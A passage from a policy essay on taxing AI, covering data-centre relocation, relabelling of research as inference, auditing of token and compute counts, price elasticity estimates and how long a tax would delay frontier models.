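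New Jersey had repeated Sweden's mistake by taxing the place where the service happened. The exchanges' computers didn't have to be in New Jersey, and the Tax Foundation pointed out that the exchanges could move the processing without moving staff. But the exchanges had an unusual advantage because they already owned backup sites that could take over in an emergency, while a laboratory that keeps all its chips busy has no spare set in another country.

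### Virginia's tax on data centres

Virginia introduced the first American state tax aimed at data centres' electricity on 1 July this year. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until 30 June 2028, and the state will keep no more than $600 million a year (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger called the tax a compromise that would make the industry pay "its fair share" (Bloomberg Tax, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*, 2026).

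Virginia still gives data centres more than it takes from them. Operators pay no sales tax on much of their equipment, an exemption that saved them an estimated $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. A company that left to avoid the electricity tax would also lose the exemption, unless its new state offered one too. So if the data centres stay, that will be weak evidence of how they would respond to a heavy tax.

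The charge is also small compared with the cost of moving. Suppose an AI data centre draws 100 megawatts all year, enough for about 67,000 chips with their cooling. Its owner would owe $9.6 million a year, or 0.8 percent of what the chips would earn at $2 an hour. If moving the chips left them idle for a month, the owner would lose about $97 million, about as much as ten years of the tax would come to.

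Existing data centres will therefore almost certainly stay. The tax could have more effect on where companies build new ones, but a tax that ends in two years matters little for a building that will last for decades. Companies may care more about whether Virginia will renew or raise the tax.

The limit on revenue also makes the tax a poor way to slow the industry, because the effective rate would fall as the industry grew. The state reaches the $600 million limit when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, and it refunds anything above that in proportion to what each operator paid. If data centres used twice as much electricity, the effective rate would drop to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

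E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that the technology industry had long protected its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave. That threat weakened this year because other states had begun to consider restrictions or moratoriums. If enough states become less welcoming at the same time, they can make relocation harder without signing an agreement. But other countries may still want the data centres.

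### Data centres, providers and users

A government could tax AI where the chips run, where the company that provides the model has its home, or where the customer is.

| Tax on | Who could escape by moving | Who would still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the country | A developer that uses chips abroad | A foreign company that uses chips in the country |
| Providers based in the country | Customers who switch to a foreign provider, and providers that move their headquarters | A domestic provider that uses chips abroad |
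| Customers in the country | A laboratory that uses its own model for research abroad | A foreign provider that sells to those customers |

A tax on data centres is the easiest to collect but resembles Sweden's tax on brokers. It would be especially weak if it applied only to research, because a laboratory could avoid it without moving any chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips at home and 100,000 abroad, and at each site half serve customers and half do research. The laboratory could serve all its customers from home and do all its research abroad. The taxed research would fall from 50,000 chips to none, but the laboratory would do as much research as before.

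A tax on providers avoids this problem if it counts research by the whole company, wherever the chips are. Calero's tax on research compute would have to work this way. The company could move its headquarters, but it would have to relocate or replace staff and might lose access to investors, government contracts or export licences. A start-up could avoid these difficulties by founding the company in an untaxed country, just as a British entrepreneur can choose to list shares in one from the start.

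A tax on customers, which Irwin and colleagues favour, comes closest to Britain's tax but is weaker. Someone who buys a share needs the state to recognise them as the owner, but an answer from an AI model is just as useful if nobody paid tax on it. A government would need another way to make foreign providers comply, such as blocking payments to those that don't register. It could also let businesses deduct AI costs from their taxable profits only if they could show they had paid the tax.

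A customer tax would also miss the research that a laboratory does with its own models, since no customer pays for it.

### Switching to foreign or open-weight models

Opponents of a token tax often say that customers would switch to foreign providers or open-weight models. Switching would be easiest under a tax that covered only domestic providers, or one like Mark Cuban's, which exempts open-source models. Whether customers switched would depend on the alternative's quality as well as its price.

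Suppose a company uses 100,000 tokens per task. A top model costs $5 per million tokens and completes 90 percent of the tasks, while an untaxed open-weight model costs $1 per million and completes 80 percent. A person has to fix each failure, at a cost of $5. Including these fixes, the average task costs $1.00 with the top model and $1.10 with the open one. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens raises the top model's cost to $1.05 per task, so the company keeps using it. The company would switch only if the tax rose above $1 per million tokens.

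If the open model completed 81 percent of the tasks, it would cost $1.05 per task, and the 50-cent tax would just make the company indifferent between the two models. At 83 percent, the open model would be cheaper even without the tax. A tax therefore moves customers who were already close to switching, and there are more of them when the gap in quality is small. Predicting how many would leave requires knowing how the models compare on each customer's own work. A company that sends appointment reminders may be happy with a two-year-old model, while one that writes difficult software may not.

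The biggest users would have the most reason to learn how to avoid the tax, as with the large American investors in Sweden. They could run an open-weight model on their own hardware, but that takes staff and equipment. At 50 cents per million tokens, an office that used 100 million tokens a month would save $50 by escaping the tax, less than an afternoon of an engineer's time would cost. A company that used 100 billion tokens would save $50,000 a month, enough to hire a small team.

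Switching to open-weight models would have mixed effects on safety. Frontier laboratories would lose revenue, which might slow their research a little. But fewer requests would go through providers that watch for misuse and can cut off a customer. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can remove such safeguards, so a tax that pushed people towards these models could make some kinds of misuse harder to stop.

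### Following the model across the border

A government can reduce the gain from moving by attaching the tax to the product, as Britain does. Under a border adjustment, a developer who trained a model abroad would owe the same tax when it went on sale as one who trained it at home. Mowshowitz's suggestion that officials ask whether anyone has paid the tax on a model they find in use would have the same effect.

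Under the invented tax schedule for Calero's design, a frontier laboratory with $20 billion of research compute would owe $14.4 billion. If it moved abroad, a border adjustment would require it to pay the same amount to keep selling in the taxing country. It would pay if it expected $20 billion in profit from customers there, but if it expected only $10 billion, it would leave that market and continue its research with less money. A border adjustment therefore works better for a country with many valuable customers, and best for a group of such countries.

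A government could hardly check how much compute a foreign laboratory had used if the laboratory withheld its records. The adjustment would also have no effect on a developer that gave its model away or kept it for its own research. A model kept for research might be the most dangerous project of all if it was speeding up AI development.

The supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated that a few governments could also tax the chips before they left the factory or the country. At last year's price of a little over $31,000 for an H100, a 20 percent tax would add about $6,250 per chip, or 18 cents an hour over four years of constant use. The owner couldn't avoid the tax by moving the chip afterwards.

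But a chip tax would miss the chips that companies already own, and it would fall on hospitals and weather services as much as on frontier research. Once a laboratory had paid the tax, it would owe nothing more for running another experiment. The tax would also encourage countries outside the group to make their own chips, although that could take many years.

### Agreement among a few states

Finance ministers usually reply to the Swedish example by proposing that all countries adopt the same tax. The Swedish National Debt Office's *European Commission proposal for a directive on a common system of taxation* (2011) accepted that a tax that was not global would raise little money, but argued that a global one would do more damage. If traders could not move, trading that the economy needed would become expensive or stop. It described relocation as an advantage, because markets could keep working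 despite the tax.

That argument also applies to harmless uses of AI. If a tax on every API call made medical software too expensive in one country, patients would be better off if its makers could use servers in another. But the argument doesn't apply to research that could cause a catastrophe, because people in the taxing country would face the same danger wherever the laboratory was. A group of states would therefore do better to agree on a narrow tax on frontier research than on a broad tax on AI.

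The agreement would need to include only the countries with enough chips, electricity and skilled people to host a frontier laboratory. These would have to include the United States and China, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does. Sweden's experience shows how much damage a single outsider can do. London could take Stockholm's business without building much because it already had the brokers, the investors and the same trading hours. An untaxed country with unused power and a large stock of chips could take AI work in the same way, while one that first had to build power stations would be much less of a threat.

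### How mobile frontier training is

Nobody has taxed frontier training heavily enough to show whether it would move. Virginia could provide some evidence if officials compared applications to build new data centres there and in neighbouring states, using records that start before lawmakers began to discuss the tax. They would have to follow the applications for several years because companies may take time to respond. American investors took about three years to reduce their Swedish tax payments from two-thirds of the official rate to an eighth.

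Those records would cover data centres of every kind, so the laboratories' own records would be more useful. A breakdown of research compute by site would show whether a laboratory already moves research to wherever power or chips are cheaper. Its contracts with cloud companies would show how much capacity the laboratory could use abroad at short notice. Officials would also need to know whether chip export licences allowed training there, and how many key researchers would move if the laboratory did.

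The best evidence would be a record of the time and money a laboratory spent moving a large training run from one country to another. The New York Stock Exchange was able to move a small exchange for a week because its backup site was ready. If a laboratory threatened to leave over a tax, it would be fair to ask which chips it would use abroad.

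## How payers reshape or relabel what is taxed

A laboratory that stays in the country can still lower its tax by changing how it works or how it describes its work, as share traders have done for decades. This is avoidance if the law allows the change and evasion if the laboratory lies. In both cases the tax office counts fewer taxable units while the activity continues.

### Owning a share without buying it

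Britain taxes the transfer of a British share wherever the trade takes place, but an investor can profit from a rise in the share's price without owning it. In a contract for difference, a provider pays the investor if the price rises, and the investor pays the provider if it falls. HMRC's *Stamp Taxes on Shares Manual* explains that opening or closing such a contract involves no purchase of a taxable security, so nobody owes the tax. The provider may buy real shares to cover its risk, and if HMRC recognises it as an intermediary, it pays no tax on them either.

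In an example from HMRC, an investor takes out a contract on 10,000 shares priced at 200p. The position is worth £20,000, and the minimum deposit is 10 percent, or £2,000. If the price then rises to 220p, the investor makes £2,000, the same as someone who bought the shares, but without paying the £100 in tax that the buyer would owe.

The provider charges interest on the other £18,000. If the rate is 3 percentage points higher than the investor's money would earn in a bank, the extra interest reaches £100 after about ten weeks. The contract is therefore cheaper for people who sell before then, the people Keynes wanted to discourage.

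City AM's *Investors beat tax by using CFDs* reported an estimate that contracts for difference (CFDs) made up half of British share trading in a year around 2010. The estimate excludes 35 percent of recorded trading as duplicate reports. Without that exclusion, the share would be a third.

France's tax has a similar gap because it applies only to the change in an investor's holding between one trading day and the next. Someone who buys 1,000 shares in the morning and sells 600 in the afternoon owes tax on 400, and someone who sells all 1,000 owes nothing. As Eichfelder and colleagues point out, this gives a trader who would have held a share for several days a reason to sell it the same day, even though the tax's supporters hoped it would encourage investors to hold shares for longer.

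Some deputies in France's Assemblée nationale have proposed an amendment to close the gap by taxing the order to buy instead of the transfer of ownership. Its supporters think the risk of avoidance is moderate because brokers already declare their trades. But the market regulator, the AMF, says that taxing same-day trades would require a thorough overhaul of the collection system, because officials lack reliable information about those trades.

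### China's worthless warrants

On 30 May 2007 the Chinese government tripled its tax on share trades to calm a speculative boom. CUHK Business School's *Did a Stamp Duty Hike in China's Stock Market Turn into Whack-A-Mole* reports a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Investors in China shrug off big drop* puts the new rate at $3 per $1,000 of shares, or 0.3 percent, so the CUHK figures probably cover both buying and selling.

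The tax did not apply to warrants, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Five of the warrants on the market were put warrants, which are rights to sell, and share prices had risen so far that these were practically worthless. If a share trades at 20 yuan, nobody gains from a right to sell it for 5.

In *The Whack-a-Mole Game*, Cai, He and colleagues used records from nearly 13 million accounts at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange to see what investors did next.

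| | Before the tax rise | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Put warrant trades per account | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| All warrant trades per account | 0.23 | 1.49 |
| Trading in the five put warrants | 28.3 billion yuan | 1,086 billion yuan |

Many newcomers arrived, and existing warrant investors traded much more. The five worthless warrants rose by an average of 2.4 yuan. Share prices cooled for about a month, then reached a record high in October.

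Share prices fell sharply on the day of the tax rise, and put warrants become more attractive when prices fall because they give holders a right to sell. Cai and colleagues therefore checked five comparison days from outside the period to see whether a falling market alone would have drawn people in. On those days, an average of about 5,200 people bought put warrants for the first time. After the tax rise, about 13,000 newcomers a day entered the warrant market for 20 days. The tax is therefore the likelier cause, but this is a single episode, and news coverage may also have drawn attention to warrants.

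The speculators ended up with something worse than shares. A tax on AI could similarly push payers into a more dangerous activity if that activity is the nearest untaxed substitute.

### Fewer and larger calls

A charge per API call would lead customers to pack more into each call. Suppose the charge is 3 cents and an office wants a model to sort 100 emails. Sending them one at a time costs $3 in tax, while pasting all 100 into one request costs 3 cents.

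Mowshowitz expected customers to write more elaborate prompts, ask for longer answers and do more of the processing outside the model. He also thought an agent that now sends a request after every step could send only one, with the provider's computers repeating the steps until the task was finished. Slesinsky wanted to discourage this sort of unattended loop, but the tax on the whole loop would be only 3 cents.

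The law could count each step inside the provider's system as a call, but the provider writes that software and could merge ten steps into one.

### Tokens of different sizes

Tokens are harder to bundle because a longer request contains more of them, but their size varies. Each family of models has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens. Irwin and colleagues note that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the tokenizer and the language. Under a flat charge per token, someone who writes in Greek could owe more than someone who asks the same question in English. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates for each family of models and each language.

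Companies also change their tokenizers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 this spring, it kept the price per token but introduced a tokenizer that turns the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. One developer measured 1.47 times as many for technical documentation, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*. Summerville found in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent for customers who had switched from the previous model, except on short prompts.

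That change increased the count, but a taxed company would want to reduce it. Suppose a provider designs tokens that hold twice as much text and doubles the price of each, so customers pay the same per page. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens now collects half as much per page, while a 10 percent tax on the price collects the same amount. A fixed charge per token doesn't fall when prices do, but a company can shrink it more easily by redefining the unit.

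### Counting operations

A tax on compute would be harder to avoid than a tax on calls, because bundling calls hardly changes the amount of arithmetic a model performs. But officials would have to decide how to count compute. AI chips can work with 16-bit, 8-bit or shorter numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits would owe the same tax if the law counts every operation equally, but about half as much if it charges by the chip-hour or counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

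Newer chips cause a similar problem. A chip that is twice as fast does twice the work in a taxed hour, so officials would have to give each new type its own rate.

An official who has no access to a developer's code would probably estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the time, the top speed, and the share of that speed the chips reached. Suppose 1,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 30 days. They perform 6.5 × 10²³ operations at 25 percent of top speed and slightly more than the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty at 40 percent. Whether the run is legal under the treaty therefore depends on a percentage that the developer knows best.

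Irwin and colleagues also object that if a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a compute tax falls by half even though the tokens replace just as much human work. As methods improve, the tax on a model with a given dangerous ability would likewise fall each year unless officials kept raising the rate.

### One task under three charges

Suppose a law firm wants a model to check contracts totaling 150,000 tokens. It could make 100 short calls, each with 500 tokens of instructions, 1,500 tokens of contract and a 200-token answer. Or it could make two long calls, each with the same instructions, half the contracts and a 10,000-token answer.

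The small model in the table has 20 billion parameters and costs 50 cents per million tokens. The large one has 200 billion parameters and costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The table assumes two operations per parameter for each token and leaves out the extra arithmetic that long texts require. The rates are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is across each row.

| | 100 short calls, small model | 2 long calls, small model | 2 long calls, large model |
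|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 220,000 | 171,000 | 171,000 |
| Operations | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 68 × 10¹⁵ |
| Price before tax | $0.11 | $0.09 | $1.26 |
| Tax of 3 cents per call | $3.00 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Tax of 50 cents per million tokens | $0.11 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Tax of 1 cent per 10¹⁵ operations | $0.09 | $0.07 | $0.68 |

Without a tax, the firm would use the small model. Under the charge per call, it would first try giving the small model half the contracts at once. If the small model made too many mistakes with such long texts, the firm would switch to the large model, as Mowshowitz predicted, because that would cost about $1.32 and the short calls would cost $3.11. The token charge leaves the small model much cheaper but taxes both models equally for the same work. Only the charge on operations taxes the large model more.

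### Research under another name

A developer can keep accurate logs and still hide research, because much research now consists of running a finished model. A laboratory's chips do the same kind of computation when a model writes practice problems for its successor as when it answers customers. Calero warns that a laboratory determined to escape the limits could record research as inference.

Calero's own rule, which counts all work that helps a company's research, could cover most of a chat service if the company later trains on its customers' conversations. A narrower rule, such as one based on the main purpose of the work, would exempt the chat service but give companies more room to argue about what counts. He also mentions internal work outside research, such as a finance department's use of the company's model, but the same agent that writes a budget could also write training code.

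Companies could also split their research among separate firms to lower the tax. Treating related companies as a single taxpayer would cover subsidiaries, but it would miss an independent contractor that runs experiments on its own chips and sells the results to a laboratory. Assigning the compute to whoever receives the results would cover the contractor, but this rule would need an exception for universities, whose published findings help every laboratory.

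### Charging on two measures

Under Casar's proposed bill, a company could lower its tax only by reducing both the value of its tokens and its AI sales. Casar chose two measures because companies might redefine the token. But the bill would tax the value of tokens, not their number, so switching to fewer, larger tokens would save a company little even without the second measure.

The two measures work better against a company that changes what it sells. If it stopped selling tokens and charged $5 for each finished report, officials could tax the sale without valuing any tokens. If it gave away an AI assistant with a $30 office subscription, it might report no AI sales, but officials could still tax the market value of the assistant's tokens. They could do so only if the law covered all the tokens a company processes, not just those it sells.

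The tax is easier to avoid with open-weight models, because a company that deploys one owes the tax only if its purpose is to reduce workforce costs. An employer that gives fifty retiring employees' work to a model could say it deployed the model to improve its service.

A research tax could also use two measures, charging a laboratory on its reported operations or on its chip-hours at a standard rate, whichever is higher. The laboratory could then gain little by understating how efficiently its chips ran.

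### Checking reports against chips

Calero's rough check, which subtracts the compute used to serve customers from all the compute a company owns, depends on knowing how fast the chips process tokens. Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. It reports 300 million for research, 500 million for customers and 76 million idle. It billed customers for 2 quadrillion tokens. If a chip processes 5 million tokens an hour, serving those customers took 400 million chip-hours, which leaves 100 million of the reported 500 million unexplained.

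The laboratory could reply that its chips process only 4 million tokens an hour, which would make the figures match. It could therefore hide 100 million chip-hours, worth $200 million at $2 each, behind one disputed speed figure. Auditors would have to measure the speed themselves, on the laboratory's own models and with a normal mix of requests.

Auditors could do some of this now with a cooperative developer, because developers track their own compute closely and cloud companies keep records of what they rent out. Auditors would also need a full count of the developer's chips. Researchers have proposed an international register of advanced chips, but none exists. A developer could therefore leave out chips that it rents abroad or holds through another company.

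### Audits of token counts

A provider could also report a false number of tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, tested a way to catch providers that overcharge customers. A model can write the same word as one token or as several, so the text doesn't reveal how many it used. The auditor sends the provider prompts and estimates how many tokens the model would normally have needed for each answer.

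The auditor's score starts at 1. After each answer, the auditor multiplies it by 1 + λE, where E is the number of excess tokens and λ is a weight, and flags the provider if the score passes 20. If the provider adds five tokens to every answer and λ is 0.01, the score grows by 5 percent with each answer and passes 20 after 62 answers. An honest provider's excess averages zero, so its score has at most a one in twenty chance of ever passing 20. In tests on open models, the method flagged dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

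The method needs the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, which commercial providers don't normally share in full. It is also designed to detect counts that are too high, while a tax gives providers a reason to report counts that are too low. Customers' bills would help the tax office detect underreporting. If a provider charges $5 per million tokens and owes 50 cents in tax on them, leaving a million tokens off both the bill and the tax return would lose it $4.50. To gain from underreporting, it would have to bill customers for more tokens than it reported, and the tax office could compare the two figures.

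Bills are less useful for the hidden tokens that a model produces while reasoning, because the customer never sees them. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three recent auditing methods and found that dishonest providers could evade them. It concludes that more transparency can't guarantee an accurate count while the provider controls the evidence.

Irwin and colleagues accept that much of this remains unsolved. They think only the last of the three stages in their audit plan, in which a company opens its system to an auditor, would work today. Such access has a legal precedent. As Artola Velasco and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system after other checks have failed, although the Act's purpose is not to collect taxes.

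Irwin and colleagues take the idea of a standard charge based on average use from Norway's taxation of natural resources, but nobody has worked out how to set and update the averages for AI. A standard charge per run would also have the same problem as a charge per call, because customers could save money by doing the same work in fewer, longer runs. A standard charge per chip-hour would avoid this problem.

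For the longer term, they propose research on watermarks that certify a token count and on secure areas within a chip that can prove which program ran. They also want monitoring built into the hardware, mainly for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and have no cloud provider to check them. These are research plans that no tax office could use yet.

### Easy to count or close to the harm

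A tax on electricity, such as the one in the Salinas bill, is hard to avoid by relabelling, because renaming an experiment doesn't change how much electricity it uses. But the meter reading doesn't show whether that electricity ran a weather forecast or helped a model improve its own code.

A tax on experiments that make models better at designing weapons would target the harm much more directly. But someone would have to read each experiment's plan to decide whether the tax applied, and a company could describe the same experiment as vaccine research. Taxes that target the danger more directly depend more on judgement, which gives companies more to dispute.

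A government could reduce this problem by assuming that all compute at a frontier laboratory is research unless the laboratory proves otherwise. In the earlier example, the laboratory would start with 876 million taxable chip-hours and deduct those it could support with customer invoices. It could no longer escape the tax by renaming a job in its own logs, because a customer would have to confirm the work. It might still invent customers or sell to a friendly company that sent the results back, but other people would have to take part, and they would leave records too. Honest laboratories would bear the cost when their work for customers was hard to document, as with a free chat service.

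### A trial without a tax

No tax is needed to test whether officials could meter research. A laboratory could open its records to outside auditors for six months. In a randomly chosen half of the weeks, a small team inside the company would relabel 1, 5 or 20 percent of its research compute as customer service. The auditors would estimate the true amount of research compute for every week without knowing which weeks' records the team had altered.

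The results would show how much hidden research the auditors found and how often they wrongly accused the laboratory in weeks when it hid nothing. Even small hidden amounts matter because, under the invented schedule, a laboratory that hid 5 percent of its $20 billion of research compute would save $1.5 billion in tax.

Two groups of auditors should examine the same logs separately. If they disagreed about which jobs were research, the problem would be the definition, and better meters wouldn't fix it. Even a good result might overstate how well the definition would work in practice, because employees in a trial have less reason to be cunning than a company with $1.5 billion at stake.

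## How far a tax cuts AI use, and how long the delay lasts

Even if officials collected an AI tax in full, and no developer moved work abroad or disguised research as customer service, the tax might not delay dangerous models for long. A tax makes each dollar buy less computing, but developers' budgets keep growing and their chips and software keep improving. At current rates, a tax that doubled the price of computing would set frontier models back by about three months.

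### How buyers respond to the price

If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, a tax at rate t leaves this fraction of the original use:

(1 + t)^(−ε)

Most of the evidence on ε comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied open-weight models that several companies host there. The hosts charge different prices for the same model, which helps separate the effect of price from that of quality. A host that charged 1 percent more served about 1.1 percent fewer tokens.

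A general tax would probably have a weaker effect, because it would raise the price at every host, whereas a customer who leaves one expensive host can get the same model from a cheaper one. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for some customers, partly by price, so part of the response to price comes from its routing rules.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates elasticities for larger groups of models, such as all of one company's cheap models. The average was 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market. These figures still include customers who switched to another company.

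Lisk's equation also implies an elasticity of about 0.1 for a price rise that affects every model on OpenRouter at once. This is the price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by the half of the market that Lisk assumes lies outside OpenRouter. But it is an extrapolation, because Lisk's method filters out anything that affects all the models in the same week.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found an even weaker relationship between price and use. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. That figure probably understates how sensitive customers are to price, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use.

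| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Fall in use, 10% tax | Fall in use, 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI*, comparing different models | 0.06 | 0.6% | 4% |
| Lisk's equation, all models at once | 0.1 | 1% | 7% |
| Lisk, one company's group of models | 0.78 | 7% | 42% |
| Demirer and colleagues, one host of an open model | 1.11 | 10% | 54% |

An elasticity of a few tenths seems most likely for the first few months of a general tax. At 0.3, a 10 percent tax would cut use by about 3 percent. The response could grow over time because, as Demirer and colleagues note, firms may take a while to decide how much to use AI.

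A tax would also affect some users more than others. *State of AI* describes businesses with critical tasks as willing to pay high prices and hobbyists as very sensitive to cost, so a small tax would mostly discourage hobbyists.

### A summer of discounts

AI use can change more when one company changes its prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of the model, by about 80 percent and the price of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20 percent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that during discounts from 27 July to 14 August, daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra to 5.6 times. Use of Sol, the most powerful version, which had no discount, rose by only a tenth.

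If customers paid the prices Axios reported, the elasticity was 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra. Terra's figure is too high to describe demand for AI in general. Either the discount on OpenRouter was larger than 20 percent, or many customers came from competitors. OpenRouter found that most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other laboratories. A tax on every laboratory would not give customers this reason to switch.

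Prices rose when the discounts ended, but OpenRouter reported that average daily use was higher afterwards than during the discounts, mostly because of a few very large customers. Once a company has built its software around a model, it may keep paying when the price goes up. But these were new models in a fast-growing market, so their use might have risen even more if the discounts had continued.

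The OpenRouter data also suggest that a 10 percent tax probably wouldn't drive most customers to untaxed open-weight models. In Lisk's estimates, customers who left a closed model because of its price were far more likely to choose another closed model than an open one. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens. That price gap is much larger than the one a 10 percent tax would add.

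Growth would soon hide the effect of a modest tax. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled in six months, from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion tokens. At that pace, use would recover from a 10 percent fall in about two and a half weeks and from a 42 percent fall in about three months.

### Calculating the delay

Effective compute is the useful measure for the development of new models. It counts better software as if it were extra computing, so a new training method that achieves the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute.

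Suppose a developer's spending grows by a factor b each year, and the effective compute it gets per dollar grows by a factor g. Its effective compute then grows by b × g a year. Under a tax at rate t, the same total spending buys only 1/(1 + t) as much. The developer reaches each level of effective compute late, by the number of years d that growth takes to make up the difference:

(b × g)^d = 1 + t

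d = ln(1 + t) / ln(b × g)

If spending triples each year and each dollar buys four times as much effective compute as the year before, total effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A 100 percent tax then delays that growth by about 3.3 months. A 900 percent tax, which makes computing ten times as expensive, delays it by about 11 months. A one-year delay would require a tax of 1,100 percent, which would raise the cost of a $2 chip-hour to $24.

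Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that software improvements make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Effective compute, which combines training compute with these software gains, therefore grows about 15.6-fold a year.

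| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay, 10% tax | Delay, 100% tax | Delay, 900% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 12-fold | 14 days | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| Epoch AI's figures for the frontier | 15.6-fold | 13 days | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| Compute grows only as fast as total chip sales (2.5-fold) | 7.5-fold | 17 days | 4.1 months | 14 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 23 days | 5.6 months | 18 months |
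| Software improves 60-fold a year | 300-fold | 6 days | 1.5 months | 5 months |

The last row uses the estimate in the title of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. It measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, so it may apply better to a company copying last year's best model than to one building the next. A commenter on the post thinks the estimate is too high.

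Based on Epoch AI's frontier figures, Casar's 3 percent tax would delay a laboratory by about four days if it applied to all the laboratory's compute.

The delay gets longer if spending slows, as it eventually must. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Frontier laboratories could grow faster than the industry only temporarily, by taking a larger share of its chips.

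### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that a developer's total spending, including the tax, stays the same. That is equivalent to an elasticity of exactly 1. More generally:

d = ε × ln(1 + t) / ln(b × g)

Here ε is the developer's elasticity for training and research compute, which could be very different from its customers' elasticity for tokens. With Epoch AI's frontier figures, a 100 percent tax delays a developer by 1.5 months if ε is 0.5 and by 6 months if ε is 2.

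A laboratory that thinks it is in a race may raise more money to pay the tax, which would put ε below 1. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of this year, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an analysis suggesting that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The three-month estimate may therefore be too high for the best-funded companies.

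But the tax could also slow the growth of spending because, as Calero points out, revenue attracts the investment that pays for research. If a tax reduces yearly growth from 3.5-fold to 3-fold, the laboratory falls behind by a further two-thirds of a month each year. After four and a half years, the slower growth has delayed the laboratory as much as the 100 percent tax itself did.

Progress in software could slow too. If it depends entirely on experiments, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a laboratory that can afford only half as many experiments will also develop worse algorithms. Its delay would eventually equal the time its compute takes to double, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.2 months for frontier training. A 100 percent tax could therefore cause a delay of about five months instead of three.

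A tax can also have the opposite effect by giving developers more reason to save compute. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes how the company used its own model to improve the software that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. That saving would cancel a 25 percent tax on serving costs.

A shortage of chips can also keep a tax from reducing AI use. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Suppose a cloud company rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour and has customers waiting who would pay $2.40. A 10 percent tax raises the price to $2.20, but the company still rents out every chip. The tax would delay AI only if it later led companies to build fewer chips and data centres.

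During a chip shortage, a tax on customers' tokens could speed up research. If a laboratory has 50,000 chips serving customers and 50,000 doing research, a tax that cuts customers' use by 7 percent frees 3,500 chips. The laboratory could move those chips to research, raising its research compute by 7 percent until the lost revenue affects its budget.

### How soon cheaper models cancel a tax on use

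A tax makes users wait longer for a given AI ability to become cheap enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tax that doubles the price adds ln 2 / ln 13 years, or about three months, to the wait.

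That is an average over the life of an ability. When models first reach a score, the cost of achieving it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Doubling the price would therefore delay the spread of a brand-new ability by about two months and that of a two-year-old one by more than five. If new abilities are more dangerous than old ones, a percentage tax would give society less extra time to deal with the more dangerous abilities.

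Roodman and Bye accept that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for. A company that uses an agent also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the work, and one of their readers expected those costs to fall much more slowly. If so, each percentage point that a token tax adds to the total cost would cause a longer delay, but the tax would also be a smaller share of that total.

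AI use inside laboratories is growing even faster. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a 100 percent tax halved that use, about a month of growth at that rate would restore it.

### A fixed charge that grows as prices fall

A charge of 50 cents per million tokens raises a price of $10 by 5 percent, a price of $1 by 50 percent and a price of 10 cents by 500 percent.

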